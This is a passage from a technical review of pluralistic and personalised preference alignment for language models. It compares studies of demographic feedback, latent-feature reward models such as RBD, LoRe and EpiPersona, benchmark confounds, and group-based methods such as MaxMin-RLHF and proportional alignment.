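Differences between groups can also affect how a trained chatbot behaves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal amounts of data from both groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven language models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the output.

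Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', by 0.049, and models trained on White participants' ratings showed more than those trained on Black participants', by 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant. Compared with an untrained model, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083. Relative to these overall effects, the choice of group had a modest effect on toxicity and a considerable one on emotional awareness.

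How the developer handled disagreement among raters affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Training on the majority vote of each response's raters lowered toxicity by 0.158, while training on every rating lowered it by 0.242. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's.

Ali and colleagues measured how much the members of each group agreed on toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The values were between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained on women's ratings reflects an average over women who often disagree with one another. The study also doesn't show that women would prefer that model, because another language model judged the output.

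### Labels that move predictions the wrong way

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) examined whose ratings descriptors help predict, rather than whether they help on average. They gave 23 language models a text and a demographic description such as "Black" or "woman", and recorded the probability each model assigned to each point on a five-point rating scale. They then compared these probabilities with ratings by members of the group, taken from the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data in *Beyond Demographics*.

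Their score is based on the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to make the two distributions match, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. They divided this distance by its maximum of 4 and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. They calculated the score with and without the description and took the difference. This comparison is essentially the audit that Wu and Bodhwani recommend for group labels.

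Without a description of the annotator, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. For base models, which have learned only to continue text, adding a description improved the match for every group on average. For instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and behave as assistants, the average effect was close to zero. In these models, the match improved for White annotators and men but worsened for Black and Asian annotators and women.

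Asking an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its score for Black annotators by 0.033 across the three tasks. The drop was 0.074 on offensiveness, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction. For Black women, the drop was 0.087. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but didn't make better use of the annotator descriptions.

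The next table helps explain these losses. The first column shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating is from the average of all annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second shows how far the description moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

| Group | Actual difference from the average | Shift caused by the description |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
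| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators by about half and introduced a difference for women that barely exists in the data. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the description activates a stereotype about who takes offence, and name instruction tuning as a possible source.

A description can also improve the score for reasons unrelated to the group it describes. On politeness, the models' ratings without descriptions averaged 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Adding descriptions tended to raise the ratings, which brought the models closer to nearly everyone. But only 5 of the 11 descriptions moved the ratings in the same direction that the group differed from the average. A better match after adding a description is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about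 the group, unless the developer also checks the direction and size of the shift.

The study covers three tasks in English. Each text has only about six ratings in total, so the distributions for individual groups are rough. The researchers repeated the comparison with a measure less sensitive to the spread of the ratings, and the split between groups remained.

These errors come from what a language model already associates with a label. Estimating Γ from a group's own choices doesn't rely on those associations. If women and men in the data choose alike, their estimated weights will be similar. This method requires enough choices from every group, including the small ones. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore warn against treating demographic prompts as a substitute for recruiting annotators from those groups.

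## Whether latent models find real differences between people

Latent-feature models don't need labels such as "Black" or "woman", because they estimate each person's weights from that person's choices. But they did best in tests where researchers had constructed the disagreement. With real users, a model with personal weights can beat an ordinary reward model without learning anything about individuals.

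Suppose an existing reward model gives too little weight to detail, and everyone who supplies comparisons wants more of it. Fitting separate weights for each person will improve the predictions, but so would fitting one new set of weights for everybody. To show that personal weights capture real differences, a researcher has to compare them with shared weights fitted to the same data, or check whether each person's weights predict that person's choices better than someone else's weights do.

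### A shared part and a personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to make this comparison. It computes shared features as LoRe does, from a response's embedding (the 4,096 numbers by which a pretrained reward model represents it), and splits each person's weights into a population part w̄ and a personal part δ:

r(x, y) = φ(x, y)·(w̄ + δ)

Training fits φ, w̄ and everybody's δ together, with a penalty on the size of each. The penalty on δ is a form of partial pooling: it keeps each person's estimate close to the population's unless their choices are strong evidence that they differ. After training, the researchers set every δ to zero and measure held-out accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same, the δ terms contributed nothing to it.

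On Community Alignment, they used data from 200 people who had each supplied at least 50 pairs in English (median 225). They held out 20% of the conversation turns for tuning and another 20% for testing, and repeated the fit with five random seeds at each of five sizes, from 1 to 20 features. The base reward model, which supplied the 4,096 numbers, predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and RBD predicted 67.0%. The personal part changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, a difference of about six pairs out of roughly 9,000 held out.

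The PRISM test included 1,029 people, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. The shared direction w̄, which gives everyone the same preferences, predicted 63.3% of choices on a single split, compared with 59.0% for the base reward model. Adding the personal part again brought no reliable gain. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as the weights of a randomly chosen other person.

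Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty on δ had suppressed real differences. They tried nine strengths, including no penalty, and the personal part never helped. It also didn't help for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

An average over 200 people can still hide a benefit to a few of them. If four people like Ana gained 10 percentage points each, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, about the size of the reported spread. Accuracy also depends only on which response the model favours. Suppose the shared weights give a response a probability of 0.88 for someone who prefers it 60% of the time. Correcting the probability to 0.60 would cut the average loss from 0.92 to 0.67 without changing the accuracy. The correction would matter to a developer estimating what share of a group prefers each response, though it wouldn't change which response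 a chatbot gives this person.

### Adapting to new users

Latent models should be most useful for new users, who supply only a few comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, for example, describes a method that infers a user's rewards from about ten responses. Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD in this setting by fitting it to 140 of the Community Alignment users, freezing the shared parts, and estimating only δ for the other 60.

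| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Personal weights did not improve the average at any number of pairs. With five or ten pairs, they mostly fitted noise. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues began to outperform a pooled model after ten comparisons, but its users were artificial and differed sharply in their tastes. The shared weights did carry over to new people, where they outperformed the base reward model by 2.9 points.

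### What the shared direction rewards

A simple preference for longer answers does not explain the shared gain, because picking the response with more words would have predicted only 50.8% of the choices in Community Alignment.

To look for other explanations, Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared direction with directions for 11 named concepts, such as confidence. For each concept, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in that quality, and subtracted the average embedding of one kind from that of the other. They measured the cosine between each concept's direction and the shared direction, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Seven concepts had higher cosines than random directions would produce, but the highest, for confidence, was only 0.08.

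Even these weak matches depend on which model wrote the examples. When two language models wrote examples of six concepts from identical prompts, the two directions for each concept had an average cosine of 0.67. For the concept of repetition the cosine was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposite, although both sets of examples looked correct on inspection. Sampling noise can't explain this, because directions from two halves of one model's examples had an average cosine of about 0.95. A developer who names a learned direction this way should therefore repeat the test with examples from several models.

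The shared direction is also specific to its dataset. When fitted to PRISM, it predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, less than the base reward model's 63.6% on the same split. The direction probably reflects PRISM's prompts, candidate responses and instructions as well as what people in general prefer.

### Recovering planted differences

A method may find no personal differences because it can't detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues planted some and checked whether RBD recovered them.

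The first control used 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. They all judged responses from the same pool, and 37% of the distinct pairs drew different choices from different users. A single shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

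RBD predicted 89% of these users' choices with a single feature, so most of the planted disagreement lies along one dimension, with some users at each end. LoRe needed two features to reach 89%. With one, it stayed at chance because its mixture weights can't be negative. RBD was much worse at telling individuals apart. In a related test, it matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction.

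The second control planted a signal in the real embeddings from PRISM. For each pair, the researchers took the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses and replaced its component along a chosen direction. They made the new component positive for one group of people and negative for the other, as if one group liked a quality that the other disliked. With no planted signal, RBD predicted 54% of held-out choices. When the planted component was half as long as the typical difference between two responses, RBD predicted 83%, using 15 pairs per person.

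Fifteen pairs are therefore enough to detect a strong division, but this one was extremely strong. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component of a real difference along a random direction is typically 1/64 of its length, so a component of one half is about 32 times larger than usual. Eldagla and colleagues report no tests at strengths between zero and this one, and they acknowledge that their method could have missed weaker preferences.

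### The dispute over LoRe's accuracy

Bose and colleagues had published much more favourable results for LoRe. They split 1,286 PRISM participants evenly into known and new users, with an average of fewer than four training examples per person.

| Method | Accuracy for known users | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One shared model | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
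| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's 10-point lead over a shared model for new users, which would have been strong evidence of personal differences. They found that the released code formatted the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. The code also used part of an internal layer of the base reward model in place of its scoring layer. After they corrected the code, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the base reward model.

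Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the formatting bug affected the published accuracies. This account is secondhand and doesn't fully explain the numbers. The uncorrected code gave 98%, but the LoRe paper reports 71%. The shared model in the same experiment used the same kind of embedding and should also have been able to use the punctuation, yet it reached only 61–64%. The published runs may have used different preprocessing. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 71% is not good evidence that LoRe finds real differences between people.

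On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe scored 3.2 points below the base reward model. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had largely memorised the training data. RBD, whose penalties prevented this, predicted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of the held-out ones.

Another result from Bose and colleagues suggests that a gain from learning shared preferences can look like personalisation. On the real choices in Reddit TL;DR, PAL beat a shared model by 4.9 points for new users when each known user supplied 100 training comparisons, but trailed it by 0.5 points when each supplied 150. PAL may therefore have led at 100 comparisons because it learned the common preferences from less data.

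### EpiPersona's gains on real users

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer more favourable evidence in *EpiPersona*. They argue that earlier models confuse stable traits with the needs of a particular conversation. Their method converts a user's past choices into vectors and replaces each with the nearest of 256 learned vectors shared by all users. Each person is thus represented by a set of recurring patterns, somewhat like PAL's prototypes. The method then combines these patterns with the current conversation to score candidate responses.

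They tested it on people who were not in the training data, using PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The test sets contain 3,033 choices from PRISM and 284 from Arena. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals for two sizes of Llama, the language model all the methods are built on.

| Method | PRISM, 3 billion parameters | PRISM, 8 billion | Arena, 3 billion | Arena, 8 billion |
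|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 56.6 ± 1.5% | 57.1 ± 1.6% | 51.9 ± 5.3% | 54.1 ± 5.4% |
| LoRe | 53.6 ± 1.8% | 51.7 ± 1.8% | 53.2 ± 6.0% | 52.5 ± 5.6% |
| VPL | 58.3 ± 1.8% | 58.2 ± 1.8% | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 54.9 ± 5.7% |
| EpiPersona | 60.2 ± 1.8% | 58.5 ± 1.8% | 59.6 ± 5.7% | 57.5 ± 5.1% |

EpiPersona had the highest accuracy in every column. On PRISM, its lead over the shared model was 3.7 points with the smaller language model and 1.4 with the larger one, and only the first is clearly outside the margin of error. The Arena test set is too small to tell the methods apart. LoRe scored 52–54% on PRISM, the second time it has fallen short of the published 71%, but this version did not start from a pretrained reward model, which may have lowered its accuracy.

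A second version of EpiPersona writes a description of what the user is likely to want in the current conversation, and another language model, the judge, uses it to predict the user's choice. Compared with giving the judge no information about the user, this raised accuracy on PRISM from 56.3% to 59.4% with one judge and from 55.9% to 59.2% with another. Given the intervals, both gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

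Neither version was tested with another person's history in place of the user's own, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the user's own history. EpiPersona learned from other PRISM participants' choices and takes the current conversation into account, so it may have learned what participants generally want in that sort of conversation. That would help even without information about the user. Removing parts of the method lowered accuracy on PRISM by 1.4 to 1.8 points, but those tests changed how the model processes a history while still using the user's own.

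### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests several personalised models on responses written to suit or disregard a particular user. The benchmark contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user, with a list of points that the user wants the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one response that covers these points and one that avoids them. The benchmark counts the response that covers them as "preferred", so the users did not choose between the two themselves.

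The models were trained on data from Chatbot Arena. Ma and colleagues tested each one with and without a profile of the user based on their earlier questions. The figures below are simple averages over the three subjects. The SynthesizeMe method summarises a user in words.

| Method | 3 billion parameters, without profile | 3 billion, with profile | 8 billion, without profile | 8 billion, with profile |
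|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The profile raised PAL's accuracy by 5.5 points with the larger language model and lowered it by 5.9 points with the smaller one. The most accurate model in the table is a Bradley–Terry model without the profile.

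PAL's low scores are weak evidence of how well it learns from comparisons, because the benchmark has only one question per user and no past choices from which to estimate mixture weights. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced PAL's usual fitting step with a network that predicts the weights from the text of the profile, and they adapted VPL to take the same text as input. The test thus measures how well these models interpret a written history, which is not the task they were designed for.

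The benchmark has a second problem. The two responses are supposed to differ only in whether they suit the user, but human raters scored the rejected ones somewhat lower for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, by 0.3 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. A classifier using only the frequency of common function words such as "the" and "of" in each response identified the preferred one 61–65% of the time. This was better than the larger Bradley–Terry model without profiles, although the classifier had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own responses. Gemini 3 Flash got 72–76% right without information about the user, and 98–99% with the user's list of points. The gap suggests that explicit criteria can be very informative, but Gemini had also written the responses from the same lists.

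### Why personal weights may add nothing

Too few comparisons per person could explain the lack of a gain in PRISM, but this explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where people with more than 200 pairs gained nothing either. Each choice yields three pairs, so the number of pairs overstates the evidence. The median of 225 pairs probably comes from about 75 choices, of which about 45 were available for training. But 30 comparisons were enough for a large gain with Barreto and colleagues' artificial users. If real users differed as sharply, RBD should have shown some benefit from 45 choices.

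Strict rubrics can also remove disagreement before any model is trained. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why PAL needed only one prototype to beat the best earlier model on Pick-a-Pic. They add that the companies and researchers who collect preference data often monitor raters' performance, and that a small fraction of users can supply a disproportionate share of the data. Both reduce the variety of preferences in the data.

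The single-prototype result shows that PAL didn't need to model personal differences to beat an older model, but not whether a second prototype would have improved it further. In simulated data with real differences between users, additional prototypes raised PAL's accuracy by 7 points, so the same comparison on Pick-a-Pic would be informative. Rubrics can't explain the results on PRISM and Community Alignment, because both projects asked people for their own opinions.

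A third possibility is that the candidate responses were too similar to reveal differences between people. This may well apply to PRISM, where after the first turn people chose between two replies from the same chatbot. The more varied responses in Community Alignment should have reduced the problem, but its prepared prompts avoided politics and physical health. Eldagla and colleagues also used only the English data, about a third of the total, so their 200 people may disagree less than the full sample from five countries.

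RBD may also be unable to represent how people differ, because it can only use differences that appear in the base reward model's embedding of 4,096 numbers. Developers trained that model on pooled choices, which put little pressure on it to preserve qualities that some people like and others dislike. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, personal weights helped only after the researchers had retrained the whole language model with rater IDs. RBD uses rater IDs to learn new features but leaves the embedding unchanged. The planted controls can't rule out this explanation, because the researchers defined the users' tastes in both controls in terms of the same embedding.

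Finally, the differences between people that persist from one conversation to the next may be small. Using annotators' ID numbers did improve predictions of their ratings, but part of that gain may reflect how harshly each person rates everything, which doesn't affect their choice between two responses.

Some of EpiPersona's results suggest that preferences depend heavily on the conversation. When a new conversation was unlike a user's earlier ones, two methods that summarise past choices in words lost 14 and 18 points of accuracy, while EpiPersona lost 4. If people's tastes were the same across conversations, their past choices should help almost as much on new subjects. But Zhang, Yuan and colleagues don't report how accurate a model without user information was on the same conversations, so the drops may simply reflect conversations that were harder to predict.

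Two explanations for the Community Alignment result are more plausible than a shortage of comparisons or the instructions to raters. The embedding may miss the relevant differences between people, or those differences may be weak or tied to the conversation. Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by asking people to repeat some comparisons weeks later. If people disagreed with one another but consistently repeated their own choices, RBD would have missed stable differences. If they often reversed their own choices, a better model of each person would improve predictions little.

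## What a latent dimension means and who counts as a group

A latent-feature model can predict people's choices accurately even if its features do not match anything people would recognise as a reason and its clusters do not match any group that people belong to. This matters if a developer uses the model to describe what somebody values or to decide which groups a chatbot should serve.

### Equivalent sets of features

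Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In a linear latent-feature model, a table V turns the embedding of a response into K features, and the weights w combine them into a reward. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a developer can replace V with VR, and w with R⁻¹w, where R is any invertible K × K table:

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = V(RR⁻¹)w = Vw

Every response keeps the same reward for every person, so the predictions and the loss don't change. More comparisons can't show which version is right, because both versions give the same prediction for every possible comparison. The penalties in RBD don't help either, because they depend only on products such as Vw̄ and Vδ.

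In the blood-pressure example, R could replace the features "plain language" and "detail" with their sum and their difference (plain language minus detail). Response A's features would change from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and response B's from (0, 1) to (1, −1). Each person's new weights would be half the sum and half the difference of the old ones.

| Who judges | Weights on plain language and detail | Weights on sum and difference | Reward of A | Reward of B |
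|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on average | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Clinicians on average | (0, 2) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Ana | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ben | (3.5, −1.5) | (1, 2.5) | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The original and new weights fit the same choices but lead to different descriptions of people's preferences. From the original weights, a developer would report that Ana values detail three times as much as plain language, and that patients and clinicians disagree about two qualities. With the new weights, everyone cares equally about the sum, and all the disagreement is about a single contrast.

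The limits on mixture weights in LoRe and PAL rule out most choices of R, but not all. For example, moving the prototypes from (2, 0) and (0, 2) to (3, −1) and (−1, 3) can leave the predictions for Ana and the two group averages unchanged. Ana's weight on the first prototype rises from 25% to 37.5%, and the average patient's falls from 100% to 75%. Neither new prototype describes the average patient or the average clinician.

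The distances between people also depend on R, which is a problem for developers who form groups by clustering weights. Suppose Carla's weights are (1.5, 2). She is 1.5 away from the average clinician and 2.06 away from the average patient, so an algorithm would group her with the clinicians. Now suppose the detail score runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. Everyone's weight on detail shrinks by a factor of ten, and the predictions stay the same. But Carla, now at (1.5, 0.2), is 0.54 away from the average patient and still 1.5 away from the average clinician, so the algorithm would group her with the patients. Developers can avoid this by grouping people by the choices the model predicts for them, which don't depend on R.

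### Checks on an interpretation

Choices can determine each person's complete reward function, the shared direction Vw̄, and which features can be built by combining the learned ones. If a developer needs separate axes, Eldagla and colleagues recommend finding the directions along which people's rewards vary most, then rotating them to make them easier to interpret. For the four rows of the table, this would give one axis, the contrast between plain language and detail. Adding Carla would produce a second axis, because her weights don't lie on the same line as the others'. The axes therefore describe the people in the sample as well as the responses.

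Wu and Bodhwani suggest several checks before anyone treats a latent component as a value or a social group. The component should reappear when the developer resamples the data, predict answers to new questions, and predict more than simple descriptors or a few earlier answers do. If the developer gives it a name, people should confirm that the name fits.

RBD's shared direction passes the resampling check. Eldagla and colleagues found a cosine of 0.9999 between directions from ten random starting points, and 0.86 between directions from five different splits of the data. People's individual directions were all close to the shared one, so the personal part contained no reproducible information about individuals.

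A stable direction can still be an artefact. In the faulty version of the LoRe code, which formatted preferred and rejected responses differently, every learned feature converged on the direction that encoded the formatting. Resampling those data would have produced the same direction, and new questions processed by the same code would have seemed to confirm it. A convincing test of transfer therefore needs data that someone else collected and processed. RBD's shared direction did poorly when transferred from the PRISM dataset to the Community Alignment dataset.

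*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier latent models improve predictions, but their components may not be coherent or interpretable by people. To test a name such as "detail", a developer could show people pairs of responses that differ strongly on the feature and ask which response is more detailed. If their answers don't match the responses' scores on the feature, the name is wrong, even if the feature predicts choices well. Clusters need a different test, such as showing members their cluster's typical choices and asking whether they recognise themselves.

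### What an anonymous split can mean

A cluster of people should also reflect lasting differences between them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a workshop paper, prove that anonymous comparisons can't establish this. They describe the answers to a single question with three quantities:

- μ is the average preference, from −1 if everyone always picks B to +1 if everyone always picks A.
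- τ is the variance of that preference between people, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of answers in which the person has no preference but the interface makes them pick one.

The share of people choosing A is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous choices reveal μ. But they are compatible with every τ and α that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If the choices between A and B split evenly, μ is 0. This could be because everyone picks at random each time (τ = 0, α = 0), because half the people always pick A and half always pick B (τ = 1, α = 0), or because nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). Personalisation would help only if there are groups with lasting, opposed preferences, and the data can't show whether there are.

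Asking people the same question twice can distinguish disagreement between people from random choice. Saravanan and colleagues show that two people disagree more often than one person contradicts their own earlier answer, and that the gap between these rates is exactly τ/2. In the blood-pressure example with equal numbers of typical patients and clinicians, two people drawn at random disagree 50% of the time. One person asked twice gives different answers 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). The gap is 0.29, so τ is 0.58. If everyone chose at random, both rates would be 50% and τ would be 0.

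This calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lasting preference is known. People who remember their earlier answer may repeat it, which would inflate τ, so the second question should come after a delay. Offering a "no preference" option identifies α directly. In simulations that satisfied all the assumptions, an algorithm given repeated answers and this option could determine when to personalise, when to average out noise and when to ask for more information. With anonymous choices alone, it did little better than guessing.

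Anonymous choices also hide how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that nobody can recover users' average reward from such choices. If Ana's reward for A is 1 point lower than for B and Ben's is 5 points higher, the average difference is 2 points in favour of A, and together they pick A 63% of the time. Two people whose rewards for A are each 0.54 points higher than for B would produce the same share. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend collecting richer feedback, such as a choice between three options.

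### Finding groups by linking each person's choices

Algorithms that find groups without labels usually still need to know which choices came from the same person. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a fixed number of reward models, one for each expected group. It assigns each person to the model that gives their choices the highest probability, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories. It avoids the problem with Carla's distances because it groups people by which model best predicts their choices.

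Once the groups are settled, the algorithm tunes one chatbot π for all of them by solving

max over π of the minimum over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)]

with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward.

The objective compares rewards across groups, but preference comparisons determine only differences in reward within each group. Adding 10 to every reward in the patients' model changes none of its predictions, but it could mean that patients never count as the worst-off group. A developer therefore has to set a common zero, for example by measuring each group's gain over the original chatbot. *MPO* (2025) also criticises the method for unstable training and for the computation needed to train several reward models.

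Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, split equally between two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group. GPT-4 then compared the tuned chatbot's answers with the original's on 50 prompts. In one of three such tests, the tuned chatbot won 57.5% of the time when judged by one group's preferences and 60.0% when judged by the other's. A chatbot tuned with a single reward model on equal groups won 56.0% and 52.0%. The larger gap, 8 points, is only about four of the 50 prompts, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

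The reward models show the danger to minorities more clearly. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 71.6% of that group's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method called PREC. Users label short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. Developers may have to validate each version of a robot's software before release, as with powered exoskeletons for medical use in the United States, so they can release only a few versions. PREC lets the developer set the number of groups, so the groups partly reflect how many versions the developer can validate.

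PREC first learns to represent the robot's movements from unlabelled recordings, then alternates between assigning users and retraining each group's reward model. A user counts fully towards their own group and slightly towards the others. This "leak" stops the algorithm from fitting a small group's model to just a few people's labels. In one of four simulated environments, removing the leak lowered the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users from 0.481 to 0.364.

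With 30 artificial users giving 50 labels each, PREC separated five groups much better than the alternatives. Its silhouette score, which is higher when users are closer to their own group than to the next one, was 0.54. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the three qualities by which the users judged the robot. Kim, Lee and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work, so neither method's groups have yet been shown to exist outside a simulation.

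### Proportional answers from anonymous comparisons

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a group as everyone who likes the same response best. The aim, called population-proportional alignment, is to give each response in proportion to the size of its group. This doesn't require linking choices to the people who made them.

The comparisons don't reveal the size of each group, but they set an upper limit. If 55% of people prefer A to B, at most 45% can like B best. The limit for a response is therefore the smallest share it wins against any other response:

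u_i = the minimum over j of P(y_i preferred to y_j)

The chatbot then gives response i with probability u_i / Σu_j.

Suppose the side-effects question has a third response, C, which briefly advises the user to ask a pharmacist. Of all users, 30% rank the responses A, B, C, while 45% rank them B, A, C and 25% rank them C, A, B.

| Response | Share who like it best | Upper limit | Share of answers |
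|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 55% | 44% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 36% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 20% |

A standard reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank A highest, because A is everyone's first or second choice. The chatbot tuned with that model would always give A. Under the proportional rule, each response gets at least 80% of its group's share, since the limits add up to 1.25 and 1/1.25 is 0.8.

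The rule also limits the benefit of lying. Suppose the people who like B best pretend to like A least. The standard chatbot switches from always giving A to always giving B, while under the proportional rule B's share rises only from 36% to 45%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that a group with share w can never raise its favourite's share above (1 + w)/2 this way.

The true sizes of the groups remain unknown, because different populations can produce the same pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the users rank the responses A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, so that every pair splits evenly. Every pair would also split evenly if half ranked them C, A, B and half B, A, C. C is nobody's favourite in the first population but the favourite of half the users in the second. In both cases, the chatbot gives each response a third of the time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues show that, with M responses,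 no method based only on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share in all populations.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share on average, while standard training left some groups with nothing. However, the chance that a person preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one was 60% with the method, down from 78% with standard training.

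The method assumes that everyone has a fixed ranking, so it would treat an even split caused by random choices as two groups of equal size. Its groups also exist only for one prompt, and the chatbot can't tell who belongs to which. In the example with three responses, someone who likes B best gets B only 36% of the time. The method suits a developer who wants to match a distribution of views, but it can't tailor answers to individual users.

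### How group boundaries affect influence

After finding groups, a developer has to decide how to combine their preferences. A common rule predicts the share of people choosing A as a weighted average, ΣαₖPₖ, where Pₖ is the share of group k choosing A and αₖ is that group's weight. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every group gets equal weight, the result depends on how the developer drew the group boundaries.

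With one cluster of patients and one of clinicians, the average is (0.88 + 0.12)/2 = 0.50. If the algorithm divides the clinicians into two clusters with the same preferences, the average falls to (0.88 + 0.12 + 0.12)/3 = 0.37, because the clinicians' influence has risen from a half to two thirds. Weighting the groups by their size prevents this, because the two smaller clusters then get a quarter each. But the sizes must come from the population the chatbot serves, which may differ from the people who supplied the comparisons.

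Duplicate clusters don't affect the MaxMin-RLHF objective, since copying a group doesn't change which group is worst off, but the objective is sensitive to whether the algorithm finds a small group. Suppose 90% of patients have the average weights and 10% have Ana's. If the algorithm treats them as one cluster and maximises the chance that a patient prefers the response they get, it always gives A, which 82% of patients prefer. If it separates the people like Ana, it does best for the worst-off cluster by giving A half the time. People like Ana then get their preferred response 50% of the time instead of 27%, while the rate for everyone else falls from 88% to 50%.

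Whether this is fair is a question of values, but the chatbot's answer depends on a technical setting, the number of clusters. A developer who uses a max-min rule should report how the result changes with that number.

### Declared groups as an audit

The strongest argument for labels is that a model can be right about a whole population while being wrong about every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer A, and the model swaps the two figures. Its total is correct, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. If the groups are patients and clinicians, and a chatbot gives each user the response the model predicts their group prefers, only 20% of users get the response they like, compared with 80% under a correct model.

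Labels make this error easy to detect. With just 20 patients and 20 clinicians, the standard error of each group's share is about 9 points, far smaller than the 60-point error. A developer who has no labels and checks only the total would find nothing wrong.

Clusters from the model under test are a poor substitute for known groups, such as patients and clinicians. If an algorithm assigns people to whichever reward model best predicts their choices, the reward models will tend to predict every cluster's choices well. Testing on held-out choices removes some of this circularity, but still can't show whether the chatbot serves patients worse than it serves clinicians. Wu and Bodhwani found that only 29 of the 70 works they surveyed met their criteria for stating both an aim and whose judgments count.

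### The case against labels

Critics argue that labels encourage stereotypes, and the exaggerated shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues measured are direct evidence for this. But those errors came from prompting a language model with a label, whereas an audit uses answers from real members of the group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend rewording the label to see whether the results hold, and they cite a measure of whether a model flattens or exaggerates the differences between countries. These tests can detect a stereotype, which the developer then has to correct.

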